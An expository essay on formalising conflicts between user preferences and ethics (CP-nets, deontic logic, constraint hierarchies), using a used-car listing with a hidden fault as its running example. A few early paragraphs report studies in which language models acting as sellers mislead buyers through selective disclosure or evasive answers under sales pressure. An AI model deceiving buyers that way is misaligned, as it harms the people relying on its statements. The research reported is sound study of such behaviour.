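# Representing conflicts between what a user prefers and what ethics permits

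## What it means for a preference and an ethical rule to conflict

Systems that choose or act for someone, from shopping recommenders to AI assistants, need some record of what that person wants, usually a ranking of the available options. Ethics provides a second standard for judging the same options. The two conflict when the person's most preferred option is one that ethics forbids or ranks low. The study of such conflicts draws on preference reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that seeks ways to represent preferences so that a computer can use them, and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

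People face the same problem without computers. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, mention a diner whose doctor has recommended a diet and a driver who would like to get home faster than the speed limit allows. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help here because it requires only that preferences be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Rossi notes in a set of slides, *Moral Preferences*, that rationality in this sense does not imply morality. One of Rossi's examples is a robot butler that should make dinner but should not cook the cat if the fridge is empty.

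### A listing for a used car

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write a listing for a used car, and the assistant knows the car has a fault. The listing can disclose the fault (D) or omit it (O), and its tone can be lively (L) or plain (P).

Disclosure and tone are features, which are aspects of an option that can take different values. An outcome is a complete option, with a value for every feature, so the example has four outcomes: DL, DP, OL and OP. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses the same setup for any number of features, each with any finite number of values. It also assumes that whoever chooses an action knows what its outcome will be. That assumption is reasonable for the text of a listing, but not for what a buyer does after reading it.

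Researchers already put language models in nearly this position. In one of the tests in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a model plays the seller of a used Ford F-150. Its instructions list the truck's faults, including a serious oil leak, and tell it to close the sale at the current price of $18,500. When the model deceives the buyer, it often does so through selective disclosure or evasive reassurance rather than an outright lie. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 1,350 sales scenarios in which a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. Some of the products were so defective that honest answers would doom the sale. Product quality affected the rate of misleading and false answers more than three times as strongly as the next factor, how the instructions treated honesty.

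The pressure can also come from the instructions themselves. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests AI agents that write marketplace listings. Their instructions include a rule against claiming attributes the product lacks, but also make beating competitors the agent's only objective. One version adds an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers.

### What the user wants

The user in the example would rather omit the fault than disclose it, and would rather have a lively listing than a plain one. Both are ceteris paribus preferences, meaning preferences for one value of a feature over another when all other features are equal. For example, if two listings are both lively or both plain, the user prefers the one that omits the fault.

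These two statements make OL the best outcome and DP the worst, with OP and DL in between. That settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only OP against DL. Each of these is better than the other on one feature, and the user has not indicated whether hiding the fault matters more than the tone. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this gap is typical because ceteris paribus statements are weak and don't specify how much of one good thing a person would give up for another.

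The user therefore has a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of outcomes may be left unranked. A total order ranks every pair. OP and DL are incomparable, which means that the ranking neither orders them nor declares them equal. Indifference is something else: it is the judgement that two outcomes are equally good. The difference is easy to state with the relation "at least as good as", from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the others:

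- The user strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A.
- The user is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.
- A and B are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

Indifference and incomparability look alike in practice, because in both cases the person favours neither option. A test that the philosopher Ruth Chang named the Small Improvement Argument can distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's case of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The same test works on the seller. Suppose the assistant finds a better opening line for DL. A seller who was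 indifferent between OP and DL should now pick the improved DL, so one who still can't choose was not indifferent.

Some philosophers reject the argument, replying that the options are comparable and we just don't know how they compare. Others reply that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. The first reply is more worrying for an assistant. If asked, the seller might answer at once that hiding the fault matters more than the tone. In that case the seller preferred OP to DL all along, and an assistant that wrote DL because "the user had no preference between them" would have overridden a preference without noticing. If the two really are incomparable for the seller, choosing DL over OP goes against nothing the seller wants on balance. So it makes sense for the assistant to ask before assuming that the lack of a known preference leaves it free to choose.

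### Why rankings need a compact language

Anyone can rank four outcomes by hand, but n yes/no features give 2ⁿ outcomes, so ten features give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A real car listing could easily have twenty, with features for the service history, the number of owners, whether the price is negotiable, and whether the photographs show the dents. Twenty features give about 550 billion pairs of outcomes, too many for anyone to compare one at a time.

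A person can state a few general preferences and let a computer work out the comparisons. The best-known language for this is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, in which a preference about one feature may depend on the values of others. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) notes that the ranking a CP-net implies can be exponentially larger than the CP-net itself, and therefore recommends reasoning directly on the CP-net.

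A large ranking built from simple preference statements usually leaves most pairs of outcomes incomparable, which the car example is too small to show. Suppose there are twenty yes/no features, with one unconditional preference for each. One outcome then ranks above another only if it has the preferred value on every feature where they differ. Two outcomes picked at random usually differ on about ten features, and it is rare for one of them to have the preferred value on all ten. The twenty statements therefore rank only about 0.6 percent of the 550 billion pairs, compared with five pairs out of six in the car example. Any rule for settling conflicts has to work even when the preferences leave most pairs unranked.

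### Ethics as a permitted set and as an ordering

Ethics can be represented as a permitted set or as an ethical ordering. A permitted set contains the outcomes that ethics allows, without ranking them. For the car listing, these are DL and DP, the two outcomes that disclose the fault. An ethical ordering ranks outcomes from ethically better to ethically worse. For the listing, the order is DL, DP, OP, OL, because disclosure matters most. A lively tone is welcome if the listing discloses the fault, but a listing that omits it should at least not oversell the car.

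| Outcome | The listing | User's ranking | Ethical ordering | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL | discloses the fault, lively tone | middle, incomparable with OP | 1st | yes |
| DP | discloses the fault, plain tone | worst | 2nd | yes |
| OP | omits the fault, plain tone | middle, incomparable with DL | 3rd | no |
| OL | omits the fault, lively tone | best | 4th | no |

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) write in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that constraints ruling out outcomes can express a very simple kind of value, but that ethical principles often come in degrees and then resemble preferences. Rossi goes further in her slides and treats an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions. If that is right, the languages that computer scientists developed for preferences might also work for ethics.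 Logic gives some support to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "better" seems to have the same structural properties whether or not it expresses someone's wishes.

The permitted set can extend below the top of the ethical ordering. In the car example, a seller who discloses the fault in dull prose (DP) does something permissible, although disclosing it in a lively tone (DL) would be better. Deontic logicians call this permissible suboptimality. *Deontic Logic* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the standard semantics, in which something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world and permissible if it holds in at least one. A common way to find the acceptable worlds is to take the best ones. Because DL is the only best outcome, that method would wrongly make the lively tone obligatory and the dull disclosure forbidden. The line between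 permitted and forbidden has to fall lower, between DP and OP, and the ordering alone does not determine that position.

The permitted set also omits what to do once a rule has been broken. Norms for this situation are called contrary-to-duty norms, and "if you omit the fault, at least don't oversell" is one of them. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used four sentences to show that such norms are hard to formalize. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These sentences can all be true together, and none follows from the others, yet every straightforward translation into standard deontic logic produces either a contradiction or a redundant sentence.

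An ordering of outcomes handles the car version easily. The best outcome that omits the fault is OP, so the tone should be plain. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) represents norms of this kind with such an ordering, and distinguishes indifferent outcomes from incomparable ones. Being the best outcome that omits the fault does not make OP acceptable. James Forrester's well-known example has the rule "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently", and it would be absurd to conclude from Doe's plan to kill her that he has a duty to kill her gently.

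*Formal Raising* (2026) produces the ordering by counting violations of ethical properties, each of which has a priority. The better of two actions is the one that violates fewer properties at the highest priority level where their counts differ. Three properties are enough for the car listing. From highest to lowest priority, they are to disclose known faults, not to talk up a car while concealing its fault, and to make an honest listing appealing. DL violates none of them, DP violates the last, OP the first, and OL the first two, which gives the ordering in the table.

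### Three kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict occurs when the user's favourite option differs from the ethical favourite. Here, the user's favourite is OL and the ethical favourite is DL. Whether a conflict exists can depend on whether ethics is represented as an ordering or as a set of permitted options. For example, a more scrupulous seller who dislikes sales talk might like DP best. That preference conflicts with the ethical ordering, which ranks DP second, but not with the permitted set, which includes DP.

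Rankings can also differ when their first choices agree. A third seller cares most about a lively tone and, other things equal, would rather be honest, which gives the ranking DL, OL, DP, OP. DL is first in both this ranking and the ethical one, so an assistant that compared only first choices would find no conflict. Now suppose the website has a short character limit, with room for the fault or the sales talk but not both. DL is no longer possible, and the seller's next choice is OL, the worst outcome in the ethical ordering, while the ethical next choice is DP. The rankings already disagreed about these options, but the disagreement didn't affect the choice until DL was ruled out. This is a reason to compare whole rankings, at least for a system that will act for the same person many times under changing circumstances.

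Finally, sometimes no available outcome is permitted. Suppose the website's form has no field for defects and rejects any text that mentions them. Only OL and OP are left, and neither is in the permitted set. Standard deontic logic excludes this case by assuming that at least one world is acceptable and that obligations don't conflict. An ethical ordering still gives an answer, OP, but the ordering alone can't show that OP is also wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) notes that a single ordering has difficulty representing real dilemmas, because it may not capture several incompatible imperatives. An assistant can usually also decline to write the listing. If refusal counts as an outcome and ethics permits it, then there is a permitted outcome after all, though the user goes without a listing. Some apparent dilemmas may therefore arise only because the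 list of outcomes was incomplete.

There are three main views on how to settle a conflict. The strictest is that ethics always takes priority. Rossi lets preferences decide only where they are consistent with the moral order, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds that moral principles in a language model's system-level instructions should take strict priority over what the user asks. A more lenient view is that a person's preferences may stand as long as their distance from the ethical ordering is small enough, and *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* turns this view into a procedure. The most permissive view is that a system may sometimes override an ethical rule, as with the soft constraints of Greene and colleagues, which allow a bad individual action if it can still lead to overall good.

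## CP-nets: writing wishes and norms as conditional preferences

A CP-net consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from one feature to another if preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. One of Rossi's slides shows a diner who prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. The graph for this diner has an arrow from the main course to the wine, so the main course is a parent of the wine. Each feature has its own table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. The table for wine has two rows:

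- With fish, white ≻ red.
- With meat, red ≻ white.

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". Each row is a ceteris paribus preference, so it compares only dinners that are identical except for the wine. A feature with ten yes/no parents needs 1,024 rows, so a CP-net saves work only if each preference depends on few other features.

### The two nets for the car listing

The user's net for the car listing has no arrows, because the user's preference about each feature doesn't depend on the other feature. The ethical net has one arrow, from disclosure to tone, because the better tone depends on whether the buyer learns of the fault.

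| Feature | User's table | Ethical table |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | O ≻ D | D ≻ O |
| Tone | L ≻ P | if D: L ≻ P; if O: P ≻ L |

These tables rank outcomes through worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that its table ranks lower, given the current values of its parents, and leaves the other features unchanged. One outcome ranks above another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. Boutilier and colleagues proved that in an acyclic net, one whose arrows never lead back to where they started, these chains give every comparison that follows from the tables. If no chain leads from A to B, some complete ranking agrees with all the tables and still puts B above A.

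In the user's net, two worsening flips start from OL. Disclosing the fault leads to DL, and making the tone plain leads to OP. From either outcome, the only worsening flip left is the other one, which leads to DP, where no feature can get worse. OL is therefore the best outcome and DP the worst. No chain of worsening flips connects DL and OP, because going from one to the other takes one worsening flip and one improving flip.

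In the ethical net, the chain starts at DL. Given disclosure, a plain tone is worse than a lively one, so the first flip leads to DP. The second flip omits the fault and leads to OP. With the fault omitted, the other row of the tone table applies and a lively tone is worse, so the last flip leads to OL. The chain passes through all four outcomes and so gives the ethical ordering from best to worst: DL, DP, OP, OL.

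### Finding the best outcome and comparing two others

Finding the best outcome of an acyclic net is easy. A single sweep first gives each feature without parents its preferred value. It then moves to features whose parents already have values and gives each one the best value from the row that applies. In the ethical net, the sweep picks D and then L. Because it visits each feature once, a listing with twenty yes/no features takes twenty steps, although there are more than a million possible outcomes.

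The sweep also works when a feature's value is fixed in advance. If the website has no field for defects, disclosure is fixed at O and the sweep sets the tone to plain, which gives OP. Boutilier and colleagues describe a viewer for medical records that uses this method. A physician's CP-net determines which images and notes appear by default. When a reader opens a scan, the software holds that choice fixed and sweeps through the rest of the record again.

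The sweep isn't enough if a constraint rules out a combination of values. The short character limit, for example, excludes DL without fixing either feature, so someone has to compare the outcomes that remain. The ethical net ranks DP above OL through the chain DP, OP, OL, which is easy to find because there are only four outcomes.

In larger nets the search can run into dead ends. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a person dressing for the evening, who always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If the jacket and trousers match, they want a red shirt, and otherwise a white one. To find out whether a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, a program can start from the second outfit and look for improvements that lead to the first. Changing the trousers to black is an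 improvement, but no later improvement can turn them white again. Changing the jacket to black works, because the colours no longer match and the white shirt becomes the better one. A program can't always tell in advance which improvement to make, and may have to go back and try another. It may also have to change the same feature many times, and in some acyclic nets the number of changes grows exponentially with the number of features.

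Boutilier and colleagues worked out how long such comparisons take for nets in which every feature has two values. If the graph is a tree, in which no feature has more than one parent, the time grows with the square of the number of features. Comparison is also manageable when features have several parents, provided the graph has no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored. For acyclic nets in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that three parents per feature are enough to make the problem hard, whereas the earlier proof needed six. Whether the general acyclic case is harder still was then an open question.

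*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that comparing outcomes in nets with cycles is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be beyond NP. Checking that such a net is consistent, so that no outcome ranks above itself, is just as hard. We can't ban cycles, because some reasonable preferences need them. A diner who wants the wine and the main course to match prefers meat with red wine and fish with white, but also prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. These preferences are consistent, and Goldsmith and colleagues point out that no acyclic net produces the same ranking.

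The computation needed to compare outcomes matters most when a system must choose between two bad options. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) worry about an agent in a dilemma where both options have catastrophic effects and there is little time to decide. Knowing the best outcome doesn't help this agent, because that outcome isn't available.

A weaker question is much cheaper to answer, and I think it takes some of the force out of this worry.

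Boutilier and colleagues show how to compare any two outcomes of an acyclic net and find one that the other does not outrank, in time proportional to the number of features. The method looks at the features on which the outcomes differ but whose ancestors (parents, parents' parents and so on) have the same values in both. If one outcome has the better value on all of these features, the other can't outrank it. If each outcome is better on at least one of them, the two are incomparable. An agent with little time can therefore always pick an option that the other does not outrank. It may not know whether the option it rejected was worse or only incomparable, which matters if someone later asks it to justify the choice.

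### The case for treating ethics like preferences

Loreggia and colleagues argue that ethical principles have the same structure as preferences, because both are priority orderings over possible decisions. If so, a machine needs a compact language for norms as much as for wishes.

They don't think one language suits every ethical theory. For an ethics of duty, which sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory, they suggest ordinary yes/no constraints. An action is permissible if it is one of several solutions to the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one. They admit that Kant's criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations of values, and propose separate sets of constraints for separate domains. They suggest CP-nets for theories that rank actions without measuring how good each one is.

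CP-nets are attractive partly because they can express norms that depend on context. Some people would object that ethical principles should be absolute. Loreggia and colleagues reply that, according to studies of dilemmas such as the trolley problem, what people regard as ethical can depend on context, sometimes for no clear or rational reason. But if people's judgements shift for no good reason, a net that reproduces the shifts records moral opinion and may be a poor guide to what is right. The car listing gives better support for context-dependent norms. Its ethical table for tone has two opposite rows, but one constant principle can justify both: the buyer should come away with an accurate idea of the car.

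CP-nets also don't require numbers. Loreggia and colleagues note that expressing even mundane preferences in numbers is tedious, and that this may be a bigger problem for ethics. People can easily agree that concealing a fault is worse than disclosing it, but they would find it much harder to say how many times worse.

Their remaining argument is that a CP-net's verdicts can be explained. A model trained on dilemmas and their solutions, instead of written norms, would give biased verdicts if its examples were biased, and it may provide no explanation for ranking one action as more ethical than another. With a CP-net, a chain of flips can serve as the explanation. OL is worse than DP because, in a plain listing, omitting the fault is worse than disclosing it, and adding sales talk to a listing that omits the fault makes it worse still. The chain helps only if it is short enough for a person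 to read.

Besides the computation that comparisons require, Loreggia and colleagues note that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, so a net might only approximate the true ethical one. Rossi's slides add that eliciting someone's preferences is already hard, and eliciting a moral ordering seems harder still. Using the same structure for preferences and ethics provides a way to store the ethical tables but leaves open who should fill them in.

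The later paper *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) uses CP-nets to represent priorities that come from feasibility constraints or business values as well as from ethics. Its example is a hiring committee whose preferences over candidates have to be checked against laws and guidelines on diversity.

### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* applies the idea to the rules of an imaginary town of cat lovers called Cattown. Its mayor, Mary, has enacted five rules:

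- Nobody may keep a dog.
- Keeping a cat is optional.
- Anyone who has a dog anyway must put up a fence.
- Fences must be white.
- Households without a dog must not have a fence.

The rule that dog owners need a fence is a contrary-to-duty norm, since it applies only to people who have already broken the ban on dogs. Standard deontic logic can't represent it properly because it evaluates obligations only in acceptable worlds, and in Cattown these have no dogs and therefore no fences. Representing the rule requires ranking unacceptable worlds as well, so that a fenced dog is better than an unfenced one but still worse than no dog.

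A CP-net makes this distinction. The dog feature has no parents, and its table prefers no dog. It is the parent of the fence feature, whose table prefers a fence if there is a dog and no fence if there isn't. The flips give this ranking, from best to worst:

1. no dog and no fence
2. no dog but a fence
3. a dog and a fence
4. a dog and no fence

This net has the same structure as the ethical net for the car listing. Having a dog corresponds to omitting the fault, and putting up the fence corresponds to keeping the tone plain. Chisholm's puzzle about Jones also has this structure, with going to help as the parent of telling the neighbours.

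The ranking includes a judgement that Mary never made explicitly. A household with a fence but no dog breaks one rule, and so does a household with a fenced dog, yet the CP-net ranks the first higher. The ban on dogs is read ceteris paribus, so among houses with a fence, those without a dog are better. Most people in Cattown would probably agree, but anyone who writes norms as a CP-net also ranks the breaches of those norms against each other, and should check that the result is acceptable.

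### Explicitly allowed or not regulated

One resident, John, wants to keep a bobcat in his garden. No rule mentions bobcats, so John concludes that he may keep it, while Mary thinks he should have asked. For cats, a rule explicitly permits people to have one or not. Legal theorists call this kind of explicit permission strong, and call a permission weak if it is only the absence of a prohibition.

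Unlike standard deontic logic, a ranking can separate the two. The rule about cats becomes indifference, so two situations that differ only in whether there is a cat are equally good. Bobcats get no table, so situations with a bobcat and situations without one are incomparable. The ranking then splits into two parts, with no chain of flips between them. This shows that John and Mary disagree about whether people may do things that the rules don't cover, but it doesn't settle their argument.

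Explicit permissions need care, because indifference has strong consequences in a CP-net. Suppose that Cattown now requires every household with a cat to hang a bell on the gate, and forbids the bell to everyone else. Cats remain optional, so having a cat is exactly as good as not having one, with or without a bell. Having a cat and a bell is then better than having a cat and no bell, which is exactly as good as having neither. Having neither is better than having a bell and no cat, which is exactly as good as having both. Having both therefore ranks above itself.

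Boutilier and colleagues found this problem in an abstract example with the same structure. If someone is indifferent between two values of a parent, their preferences about its children must be the same for both. Many ordinary rules violate this condition. For example, driving is optional, but people who drive have to wear a seat belt. One fix is to combine the cat and the bell into a single feature with four values and rank those values directly.

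### The missing statement of importance

Rossi suggests writing the moral order and the user's preferences as two CP-nets and merging them, with priority to the moral order. For the car listing, the simplest way to try this is to take the disclosure table from ethics (D ≻ O) and the tone table from the user (L ≻ P). In the merged net, DL is the best outcome and OP the worst. DP and OL are incomparable, because DP is better on disclosure and OL on tone.

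This gap is serious because the short character limit rules out DL, leaving an assistant to choose between DP and OL. The merged net does not rank DP, the honest listing, above OL, even though its disclosure table came from ethics. Neither table is wrong, but a CP-net has no way to express that disclosure matters more than tone.

Adding a dependency between features doesn't resolve the incomparability here, although *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* treats this kind as simple to correct that way. An arrow from disclosure to tone changes nothing if the user prefers a lively tone in both rows of the table. It has an effect only if the rows differ, and then the table no longer describes what this user wants.

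The ethical net ranks DP above OL, although it has no statement of importance either. Boutilier and colleagues observe that violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's, which they call somewhat surprising. The parent gains this priority because the child's preference changes with the parent's value, as the car listing shows. In the ethical net, a listing that violates only the tone preference is DP. A listing that violates only the disclosure preference is OP, because plain is the preferred tone when the listing omits the fault. DP and OP differ in one feature, so the disclosure table ranks them directly. In the merged net, the listing that violates only the disclosure preference is OL, which differs from DP in both features, and no table covers that comparison.

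Even this priority is limited. Suppose the ethical net also covers exclamation marks, which suit a lively listing but not a plain one. Compare two plain listings. One discloses the fault and has exclamation marks, so it violates the preferences about tone and punctuation. The other omits the fault and has no exclamation marks, so it violates only the preference about disclosure. The two are incomparable because the only worsening flip from the honest listing is to omit the fault, and no further worsening flips lead to a plain listing without exclamation marks. Boutilier and colleagues give a dinner example with the same structure, in which the right main course with the wrong soup and wine is incomparable with the wrong main course and everything else right. This may be fine for dinner, but most people would want an ethical ranking to put the listing that conceals the fault below the one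 with misplaced exclamation marks.

*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) adds the missing statement through TCP-nets (tradeoffs-enhanced CP-nets), which have an extra kind of arrow meaning that one feature is more important than another. If two outcomes differ only on those two features, the one with the better value on the more important feature ranks higher. Adding "disclosure is more important than tone" to the merged net gives the complete ranking DL, DP, OL, OP. The honest listing is now preferred under the character limit. The two listings that omit the fault are still in the user's order rather than the ethical one, because the tone table is the user's.

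The relative importance of two features can also depend on other features. In one of Brafman and colleagues' examples, a traveller on a daytime flight cares more about a stopover than about business class with one airline, but more about business class with another. In the car listing, disclosure could outrank tone if the fault affects safety, and the two could be unranked if the fault is a scratch on the door.

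CP-nets cannot express some orderings. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties. A CP-net can produce such a ranking only if each outcome differs from the next in a single feature, which is true of eight of the 24, including the ethical ordering for the car listing. Importance statements add eight more. One of these is DP, DL, OP, OL, the ranking of someone who thinks that a seller should always disclose faults and, less importantly, should always avoid sales talk. Without importance statements, then, a CP-net cannot express two unconditional rules in order of priority, even though it can express the more complicated ethics of the car listing.

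The last eight rankings start with two outcomes that differ in both features. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) shows that such a ranking can't be written even with importance statements. For example, someone might like a black jacket with black trousers best, then an all-white suit, then the two mixed outfits in some order. Combining the jacket and trousers into one feature solves the problem, but combining many features means going back to ranking outcomes one at a time.

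TCP-nets are also limited for ethics because their importance statements cover only pairs of features. Suppose that disclosure is more important than tone and more important than the quality of the photographs. An honest listing with a plain tone and bad photographs is still incomparable with a dishonest one that has a lively tone and good photographs, because the two differ on three features. Brafman and colleagues chose this restriction because they thought that people would rarely find it natural to compare the importance of more than two features, and that allowing it would make the nets harder to compute with. That may be right for computers and flights, but in ethics it is natural to say "disclose the fault, whatever else is at stake".

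The more general language that Fargier and Mengin study allows statements of this form, in which one value is better than another irrespective of other listed features. A single statement can put disclosure above nineteen other features. Their equivalent version without "irrespective" needs 3ⁿ statements for n other features, or about 1.16 billion for nineteen. Comparing outcomes in the unrestricted language is as hard as in cyclic CP-nets. It becomes easy again if the features follow a strict order of importance, because a program can then find the most important feature on which two outcomes differ and ignore everything below it.

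## The view that ethics always comes first

An importance statement can rank disclosure above tone. The strictest view of conflicts ranks every ethical requirement above everything the user wants, so the user's preferences decide only where the requirements leave a choice. Rossi's proposal to merge a moral and a personal CP-net is a version of this view.

The best-known philosophical model is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). It ranks equal basic liberties above the principle that governs social and economic inequalities, so a society may not give up equal liberty to become richer. Rawls calls this a lexical order, short for lexicographical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only when the first letters are the same.

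### The case for strict priority

Suppose an assistant instead weighed the seller's gain against the harm of hiding the fault. Some gain would be large enough to justify hiding it, so sellers would have a reason to exaggerate what is at stake. They could claim that the rent is due tomorrow, and the assistant couldn't check. Under strict priority, such claims don't change the answer, so sellers have no reason to make them. A seller can still mislead the assistant about the facts that determine what ethics permits, for example by falsely claiming to have repaired the leak.

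Strict priority also makes an assistant's conduct easier to check. A reviewer needs to know only what the assistant knew about the car and what the listing contains. If the assistant weighed gains against harms, the reviewer would also have to work out how much the seller stood to gain and whether the assistant's estimate was reasonable. Writing the priorities down helps too. Borning, Maher and colleagues (1989) argue in *Constraint Hierarchies and Logic Programming* that programmers should be able to state preferences as explicit constraints, alongside strict requirements, instead of encoding them in a program's procedures.

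Rawls's own argument is that a lexical order avoids the need to weigh principles against each other. People who accept several principles usually balance them by intuition. *Lexical priority* (2015) gives the example of the common-sense maxims that people deserve rewards according to their effort, their contribution or their need, which often conflict. Rawls objects that people who weigh such principles differently have different conceptions of justice, and that they can't continue a rational discussion if they can't explain their weights. With a lexical order, they only have to agree on which principle comes first.

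There is also a mathematical argument for a strict order of priority. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002) proves that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions. They resemble the conditions in the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that for three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter's strict preferences always prevail. A lexicographic rule has such a dominant criterion and uses the next one to break its ties. The argument doesn't show that ethics should come first, because a rule that put the user's wishes first and used ethics to break ties would also be lexicographic. Arrow's theorem also assumes that only rankings are available, with no measure of how much worse one outcome is than another.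 Someone who has such a measure can combine criteria in other ways.

Rawls concedes that a lexical order seems to offend our sense of moderation and that, in general, it can't be strictly correct, but he defends it as an approximation that may hold under special conditions. *On the Lexical Ordering of Social States* (1992) shows how extreme it can be: Rawls's second principle suggests that no gain to better-off people, however large, justifies even a minute loss to the worst-off. In the car example, a rule that puts disclosure first would require the seller to mention a broken ashtray even if that somehow lost them the sale. The natural fix is to limit the rule to faults that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Deciding which faults matter enough involves some of the weighing that strict priority was supposed to avoid, although it is at least done in advance and not by a seller who needs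 the money.

### Removing forbidden outcomes

The simplest way to put ethics first is to filter outcomes with hard constraints, each of which either allows or forbids a given combination of values. The system removes every outcome that violates an ethical constraint and then chooses the user's favourite from the rest. For the car listing, the constraint "disclose the fault" leaves only DL and DP, so the user can't hide the fault. The system then chooses DL because the user prefers a lively tone.

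This constraint fixes the value of one feature, so a single sweep through the user's CP-net still finds the best remaining outcome. Constraints on combinations of features are harder to handle. Loreggia and colleagues note that finding a solution to a set of constraints is computationally hard in general, but manageable for some classes of problem.

Their mapping from constraints to duties makes OP and OL impermissible, because neither is a solution. DL and DP are permissible, because each is one of several solutions. If the short character limit rules out DL, DP is the only solution and becomes obligatory. Without a character limit, DL and DP are both solutions, so neither is obligatory, and the seller's duty to disclose the fault seems to disappear. The duty reappears if we apply the mapping to values of features instead of whole outcomes. Disclosure is then obligatory because every solution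 includes it, and the tone is optional because the solutions differ on it. This agrees with standard deontic logic.

If the website's form has no field for defects, no listing passes the filter and the system returns nothing. For a writing assistant, this may be the right response, since it can decline and explain why. It is less satisfactory when doing nothing has consequences too. For example, a self-driving car's headlights might fail in a tunnel when its rules forbid both driving without lights and stopping in a tunnel. The car has to do one or the other, and a filter gives it no way to choose because it treats all forbidden outcomes alike.

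### Constraint hierarchies

Researchers developed constraint hierarchies for problems in which the constraints can't all hold at once. Alan Borning and four colleagues published a paper on them in 1987, and *Constraint Hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) presented a theory and algorithms. Much of the early work concerned interactive graphics, where users often ask for things that a program can't fully deliver. In a typical case from the University of Washington's *Soft Constraints Assignment* (2017), a horizontal line lies inside a box, and a user tries to drag one end of it to a point outside. Required constraints keep the line horizontal and inside the box, strong constraints make the end follow the mouse, and weak ones keep everything where it was. The dragged end stops at the edge of the box, level with the mouse, and the other end moves up with it.

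A constraint hierarchy sorts constraints into levels. Level 0 contains the required constraints, which every solution must satisfy. Levels 1, 2 and so on contain preferences of decreasing strength, which the system satisfies as far as it can. An error function measures how badly an outcome violates a constraint, with 0 meaning that the constraint holds. The simplest error function gives 1 for any violation, but others measure how far the outcome is from satisfying the constraint. *The Cassowary Constraint Solver*, a set of slides by Borning, gives an example in which x must be between 10 and 20, with a weak preference for x = 5. The error is the distance from 5, so the best choice is x = 10.

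To compare two outcomes, the system starts at the strongest level and moves down until it finds a level where their errors differ. That level decides the comparison, and everything below it is ignored. For the car listing, we can put two ethical rules above the user's two wishes and use the simple error function:

| Level | Constraint | DL | DP | OP | OL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclose the fault | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
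| 2 | Don't talk up a car while concealing its fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Use a lively tone (user) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Omit the fault (user) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DL and DP are equal on both ethical levels, so their order depends on the user's wishes, and DL ranks first because of its lively tone. OP comes third and OL last because of the rule at level 2. If the website's form has no field for defects, this hierarchy selects OP, whereas the filter left no options.

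The number of violations at lower levels makes no difference. Bistarelli, Codognet and colleagues give an example with six constraints in *Solving Finite Domain Constraint Hierarchies by Local Consistency and Tree Search*. An outcome that violates two constraints ranks below outcomes that violate three, because one of its violations is at the strongest level. A hierarchy, unlike a CP-net, can therefore rank the honest listing with misplaced exclamation marks above the dishonest one.

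Whoever writes the hierarchy still has to decide whether disclosure is required or only strong. If it is required, the hierarchy behaves like the filter when disclosure is impossible. If it is strong, the assistant will write a deceptive listing whenever a website leaves no way to disclose the fault. Adding refusal as a possible outcome may help, depending on how the rule is worded. Refusing to write a listing violates "disclose the fault" but satisfies "publish nothing that conceals a known fault". With the second wording, the assistant refuses, because the user's wish to have a listing belongs at a lower level.

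A hierarchy can also fail to have a best outcome. Barták (1998), in *Guide to Constraint Programming*, gives the example of a required constraint that X be greater than 0 and a preference for X = 0. Whatever positive number we choose, half of it is better. The same problem would arise for a seller who must print the fault but wants the letters as small as possible. Setting a minimum size or allowing only a finite list of sizes solves it. Barták proves that a best outcome exists if the number of outcomes that satisfy the required constraints is finite and not zero.

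### Several rules at the same level

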